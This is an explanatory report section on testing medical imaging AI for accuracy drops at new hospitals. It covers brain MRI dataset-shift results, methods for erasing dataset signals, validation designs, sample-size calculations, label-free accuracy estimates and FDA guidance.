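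They also measured how well the directions agreed. For each sequence, they calculated the offset from the dataset's centre to the average position of that sequence, as in the last column of the example. The direction-consistency score compares the offset in the new dataset (o_new) with the average offset in the training datasets (o_train):

Consistency = average over sequences of cos(o_new, o_train)

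The cosine is 1 if two offsets point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the example, B scores 1 and C scores 0.

Accuracy was generally higher on datasets with higher consistency scores. The rank correlation was 0.60 over 110 combinations of features and datasets, including three control versions of the models. Some of this correlation is built in, because the score uses the new dataset's correct labels. But a version of the score computed only from the training datasets also helped predict which features would work best on unseen data, with a correlation of 0.69 over 11 sets of features.

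Agreement in direction isn't enough for high accuracy on unseen datasets. BrainIAC and 3DINO had similar consistency scores (0.46 and 0.45), but BrainIAC's accuracy was only 0.50, compared with 0.72 for 3DINO. BrainIAC's average positions for different MRI sequences were too close together relative to the spread of individual scans.

### Why erasing the dataset signal did not help

If models fail because their features encode the source dataset, removing that information should help. The information doesn't come from pretraining. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) found that the site of a brain scan could be predicted as well from an untrained network's features as from those of pretrained networks. Even the raw scan, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, was enough to predict the site with a score of 0.95, where 0 means guessing and 1 is perfect.

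Luu and Tuchinov tried four ways of removing information about the dataset from the features. INLP and LEACE delete the directions that a linear classifier could use to identify the dataset. CORAL adjusts the features so that their averages and how they vary together match across datasets. The fourth method trains a small network to change the features until another network can no longer identify the dataset.

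For the seven neural networks, erasing the signal with LEACE reduced accuracy in naming the source dataset from 0.84–0.95 to 0.03–0.26. But none of the 32 combinations of method and features significantly improved sequence recognition on unseen datasets, and seven made it significantly worse.

The researchers attribute this to overlap between the dataset signal and the sequence signal. If the difference between T1 and T2 points in a different direction in each dataset, that direction also helps identify the dataset, so deleting it removes information about the sequence. For the neural networks, LEACE lowered sequence accuracy within the training datasets by 0.14–0.24, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by 0.01–0.05.

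Part of this loss may occur simply because seven of the 17 datasets contain only one sequence. ISLES22, for example, contains only FLAIR scans, and OASIS-1 contains only T1. Erasing whatever separates those two datasets would remove some of the difference between FLAIR and T1, even if each sequence pointed in the same direction in every dataset. Repeating the test with only the ten mixed datasets would help separate the two explanations.

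This problem largely doesn't affect the result for 3DINO. INLP lowered 3DINO's accuracy in naming the dataset from 0.95 to 0.67, while sequence accuracy on familiar datasets fell only from 0.95 to 0.90. Sequence accuracy on unseen datasets stayed at 0.72, so removing much of the dataset signal didn't help even when most of the sequence information remained.

A second task, predicting the patient's sex, gave more mixed results. Balanced accuracy on unseen datasets was only 0.51–0.69, compared with 0.50 for guessing. For the simple statistics, centring raised it from 0.51 to 0.61 and CORAL to 0.65. A shift in the features evidently caused some of that failure, so correcting them afterwards sometimes helps.

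### Can both explanations be right?

The brain MRI results conflict with a broad version of the shortcut explanation, in which features that reveal the source are enough to cause failure. 3DINO was the best at identifying which dataset a scan came from and also the best at recognizing MRI sequences in unseen datasets. The same network with random weights was worse at both.

But these results are still consistent with Zech and colleagues' experiment. A model can use information about the hospital as a shortcut when disease rates differ between the training hospitals, and Zech's team changed those rates directly. In pathology, too, some classifiers' errors correlated with the hospital that a slide came from.

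The same model may rely partly on the hospital and also represent the true signs of disease along different directions in its features at each hospital. Balancing disease rates across hospitals would make the hospital useless for predicting disease, but might leave a loss caused by the different directions. In Zech's balanced experiment, almost no loss remained, but the confidence interval for Indiana was wide enough to include a moderate one. Fine-tuning had also changed that network's features, whereas Luu and Tuchinov's models were fixed.

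It isn't yet clear how often different directions cause diagnostic errors. Luu and Tuchinov tested only scan type and the patient's sex, using linear classifiers on fixed features. Fine-tuning or a more flexible classifier might give different results. They didn't test diagnoses because few of the 17 datasets share disease labels, and in many of them the effect of the disease is hard to separate from the effect of the dataset.

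## What test would show the drop before a model is used?

The most direct test is to run the finished system on several hundred labelled cases from the hospital that will use it. With only 100 cases, a five-point drop in accuracy will usually go unnoticed. Tests at other hospitals can show that a model can lose accuracy at a new site, but not how accurate it will be at the next hospital. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels can miss a drop entirely if the model assigns high confidence to its wrong answers.

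### Five test designs

| Design | What the testers do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving one source out | Train on all sources but one, test on that one, then repeat for each source | Rules that don't carry over to a new source | Problems that all the sources share |
| External validation | Test the finished model at hospitals that contributed no training data | A drop at those hospitals | A drop at a different hospital |
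| Local validation | Test it on past cases from the hospital that will use it | A drop at that hospital | Later changes, and errors on rare diseases |
| Simulated artefacts | Add blur, noise or typos to cases with known answers | Which disturbance causes errors | Differences nobody thought to simulate |
| Silent running | Run it on current patients without showing clinicians the output | Faults in the live set-up | How clinicians respond to the output |

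Before any outside hospital shares data, developers can leave one source at a time out of training and test on it. A source is useful for this only if it has cases of every class. In the brain MRI test by Luu and Tuchinov, average accuracy on the seven datasets with only one type of scan was 0.97 with 3DINO's features and 0.85 with SAM-Med3D's. But six of the seven contain only T1 scans, so a program that called every scan T1 would average 6/7, or 0.86.

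A dataset held out for testing may still be in a foundation model's pretraining data. Luu and Tuchinov suspected this of UPENN-GBM, one of their mixed datasets. When they excluded it, 3DINO still beat an untrained network by 0.25 and SAM-Med3D by 0.20.

External validation needs enough hospitals as well as enough patients. Suppose a model's accuracy at ten outside hospitals averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between hospitals. The average for hospitals like these is known to within about 3.6 points, but accuracy at an eleventh hospital could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. Testing more patients at the same ten hospitals would do little to narrow that range.

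Simulated artefacts are easy to produce and show what caused an error, as in MedFM-Robust, but it isn't clear how well they predict a drop at a real hospital. Luu and Tuchinov compared their results with an earlier study that applied seven simulated MRI artefacts. 3DINO was the most stable model under these artefacts, followed by BrainFM and then BrainIAC, and the order was the same on unseen datasets. This match is encouraging, but three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The pathology model Phikon-v2 is a counterexample, since it did well on altered tiles despite its strong hospital signature.

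Silent running tests the system as installed, including the software that delivers the scans and runs the model. Changing that software can change the model's answer. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show an abdominal CT image that a model labelled correctly in the usual research set-up. When they ran the same model on two processors with different software, it labelled the image a chest X-ray. Splitting the calculation changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, which can change the model's answer when two answers have nearly equal scores.

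Wang and colleagues used software to alter each image slightly, trying to make the two set-ups disagree. They succeeded for 21–98% of images, depending on the model and set-up. Because the images were altered to cause disagreement, these rates don't show how often the set-ups would disagree on ordinary scans.

Silent running can't always show whether the model was correct. If the model flags a spot that the radiologist considers harmless, nobody takes a biopsy, and the hospital may not find out whether the model or the radiologist was right. Silent running also can't show whether the model will change care. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers fully followed the red alerts they saw only 19.5% of the time. A hospital needs a supervised pilot or a trial to measure the effect on care.

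### How many local cases are enough

For a model with 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 points with 100 independent cases and ±4 with 400. Suppose the developer reports 85% accuracy but the true figure at the local hospital is 80%. A local test detects the drop if the whole 95% interval around the measured accuracy is below 85%. The last column of the table shows how often that would happen.

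| Local cases | Margin of error | Chance of detecting the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 19% |
| 400 | ±3.9 points | 71% |
| 500 | ±3.5 points | 83% |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 98% |

With a test of only 100 cases, the hospital would miss the drop about four times out of five, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that accuracy has not dropped.

These figures treat the developer's 85% as exact. If it also came from 400 cases, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores would be ±5.3 points, so a measured drop of five points could be due to chance.

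Testing a model on a rare disease requires far more patients. If 5% of patients have the disease, a test on 400 patients includes only 20 who are ill. A model that finds 18 of them has a sensitivity of 90%, with a margin of roughly ±13 points. Narrowing the margin to ±4 points would take about 216 ill patients, or 4,320 patients in total. The hospital could instead add ill patients from its archive. This would measure sensitivity faster, but the share of positive results that are correct would no longer match ordinary practice.

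Testing the same cases twice requires fewer of them. Suppose a hospital adds an artefact to 400 scans, and the model loses 30 correct answers but gains 10. Accuracy has fallen by 20/400, or 5 points. Only the 40 changed answers contribute to the uncertainty, and the margin is:

±1.96 × √(40 − 20²/400) / 400 = ±0.031

The drop of 5 points is larger than the margin of 3.1. The same method can compare two models, or two versions of one model, on the same patients.

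### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling hundreds of scans takes experts' time, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from a model's confidence. A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these.

Average confidence is the simplest method. The hospital runs the model on its unlabelled cases and uses the model's mean confidence as the estimated accuracy. This works if the model's confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that it is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 0.8.

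Average thresholded confidence (ATC) corrects for a model that is generally too confident or too cautious:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled cases from familiar sources.
2. Find the threshold that leaves the same share of those cases above it. If accuracy is 80%, 80% of the cases should have a confidence above the threshold.
3. Run the model on the new hospital's unlabelled cases. The share above the threshold is the estimated accuracy.

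An invented example with ten cases from each source:

| Source | Confidences | Average | Share above 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 8 of 10 correct | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55 | 83% | 80% |
| New hospital, no labels | 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.81, 0.72, 0.64, 0.60, 0.58, 0.52 | 76% | 60% |

Average confidence gives an accuracy estimate of 76% for the new hospital, and average thresholded confidence (ATC) gives 60%. Without labels, the hospital can't tell which estimate is closer to the model's actual accuracy.

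Both methods assume that a model becomes less confident when it makes more mistakes. This assumption can fail when the model relies on a shortcut. Suppose the model that calls everyone from hospital A ill does so with a confidence of 0.9. It would be just as confident at the new hospital, where the scans look similar, so the accuracy estimated from average confidence would be 90%, although the true accuracy there is 50%. ATC wouldn't detect the drop either, because the confidences wouldn't change.

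On brain MRI, Luu and Tuchinov found that neither average confidence nor ATC helped identify the datasets on which a given model would have low accuracy. The average rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.03 for average confidence and 0.01 for ATC. Average confidence was much better at ranking models, with a correlation of 0.91. It may therefore help a hospital choose between models, but the hospital could not use it to predict whether the chosen model would fail on its scans.

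A more successful method groups the unlabelled scans by similarity and checks whether the groups differ in the same direction as the scan types did in training. Its correlation with accuracy averaged 0.37, but reached 0.79 for 3DINO and 0.92 for SAM-Med3D. However, each model had only ten test datasets, and the method requires knowing how many scan types a dataset contains.

Another approach predicts a model's external accuracy from the scores of other models. In tests on ordinary photographs, models that scored higher on in-distribution (internal) data have often scored higher on new (external) data too, with the paired scores falling close to a line. Suppose one model scores 80% internally and 60% externally, and another scores 90% and 75%. The line through these two points predicts that a model scoring 86% internally will score 69% externally.

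Medical data don't always follow such a line. In Zech's experiment, five pneumonia networks ranked in exactly the opposite order on internal data and on Indiana data, although the Indiana scores were imprecise. The eight sets of features in the brain MRI study fit the pattern better. Their accuracy with all datasets mixed had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with their accuracy on unseen datasets. But a small internal difference could still accompany a large external one, as when MedicalNet trailed SAM-Med3D by only 5 points on the mixed data but by 25 on unseen datasets.

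### Robustness tests written for the task

A hospital can't test every possible disturbance. Xian and colleagues propose writing a robustness specification for each task, a list of the situations in which the model has to keep working. Each entry should state what might go wrong with the input and which measure of performance should not drop as a result.

Many standard robustness tests instead limit how far an input may change, for example by the number of altered characters in a text. A small change by this measure may be one that no doctor would make, while a realistic change, such as a missing drug history, may exceed the limit. Xian and colleagues would give priority to realistic changes, and they provide two sample specifications:

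| | Pharmacy chatbot | Assistant that drafts MRI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Length of use | Up to 12 turns of conversation | Up to 15 turns and five images |
| Normal variation | Paraphrases, typos, missing patient details | Scanners from the four largest makers, different contrast and resolution |
| Medical content | Dosage limits, drug interactions, patient history | Position of organs, order of changes over time |
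| When it may or should refuse | Requests for prescription drugs | Images of very poor quality |
| Misleading input | Drugs that don't exist | Images that aren't MRI scans |

The entries on refusal are especially useful because they test whether a model recognizes a case it shouldn't handle. For a model that reads scans, the list could usefully include a case with a missing image.

These specifications don't include pass marks or sample sizes, and a hospital that adds them can need thousands of cases. If accuracy is 80%, measuring it to within ±4 points for each of four scanner makers takes about 1,600 cases. Measuring it for each maker at three levels of image quality takes about 4,800. A specification also covers only the problems its writers anticipated, so silent running would still be necessary. Few people would have thought to list an archive that stores some X-rays with black and white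 reversed, as Mount Sinai's did.

Xian and colleagues want professional communities to agree on the specifications so that regulators can use them. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act recognize robustness but give too little detail to guide tests for particular medical uses.

### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that counts as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, but apparently none that used generative AI. The law exempts some software that gives clinicians recommendations whose basis they can check themselves, so some hospital tools don't need FDA authorization.

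The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the most specific advice on reporting external performance. The FDA recommends that a device's labelling describe the study sites and sample size, and give a confidence interval for every performance estimate. It also considers it generally appropriate to report separate results for different geographic sites, data collection equipment and patient groups, which could reveal a drop that is not visible in the overall average. These recommendations are nonbinding, and the FDA has marked the draft as not for implementation.

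FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) acknowledges that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing clinical conditions. The agency asked how companies and hospitals measure performance once devices are in use, what data they rely on, what triggers a closer investigation and how they respond to a decline. It did not propose any new requirements.

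In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI. According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper suggests two stages of testing before release. A developer would first test the device on reusable benchmarks, then confirm the results under conditions closer to clinical use. The second stage could use past patient data, silent running (which the FDA calls shadow deployment), simulated patients, clinicians' judgements or a prospective study. Lenz notes that the FDA is still seeking advice on sample sizes and which outcomes to measure.

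Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that device manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished product and couldn't rely only on tests of the underlying foundation model. The FDA also asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates by the foundation model's supplier. This matters to hospitals too, because an update could make their local test out of date.

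The paper suggests monitoring a model after release by repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for a decline in performance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a possible trade-off in which the FDA would accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice.

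The trade-off would be risky if the monitoring were slow. If clinicians review 50 outputs a month and the model is 80% accurate, each month's result has a margin of ±11 points. Narrowing that to ±4 points would take eight months, during which patients would be exposed to any drop the tests before release missed. The hospital could also track the share of patients the model flags, which requires no labels and changes sooner. But a rise from 10% to 15% might mean that the model is failing or that more patients are ill, so clinicians would still have to check a sample.

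None of this is binding yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA paper received more than 500 comments, whose advice differed widely. Congress has also asked the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release.
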